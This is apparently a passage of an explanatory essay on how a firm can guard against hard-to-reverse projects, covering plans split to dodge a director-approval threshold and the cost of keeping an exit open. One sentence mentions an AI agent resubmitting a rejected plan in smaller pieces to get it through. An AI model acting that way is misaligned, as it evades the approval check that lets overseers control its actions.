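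A planner can also get around the procedure by splitting up the plan. Suppose directors must approve any project that would cost more than £250,000 to reverse, and the manager submits the five billing steps as five projects. If each project has its own total, the count restarts at zero each time, as Justice Kagan worried would happen with a six-hour allowance of phone data. The total should therefore be kept for the whole billing process, so that every project affecting it counts towards the same limit. This also catches innocent cases, such as two departments that each remove a different way of going back, or an AI agent that resubmits a rejected plan in smaller pieces because smaller pieces tend to pass.

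Finally, exits cost money to keep. Suppose the firm can hold the cost of a full return at £200,000 for another year by spending £60,000 on the old licence, practice for the clerks and software that lets departments switch back. If the new system turned out to be faulty, living with the faults would cost £900,000. The exit would then save £700,000, so keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of discovering such faults during the year is above

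60,000 / 700,000 ≈ 9%

The chance may well be higher than this in the first year and lower in the third, after the system has handled every season and several tariff changes. The directors should set a date to redo the calculation. Otherwise the firm may keep renewing the old licence every December, long after the last clerk who could use the program has retired.
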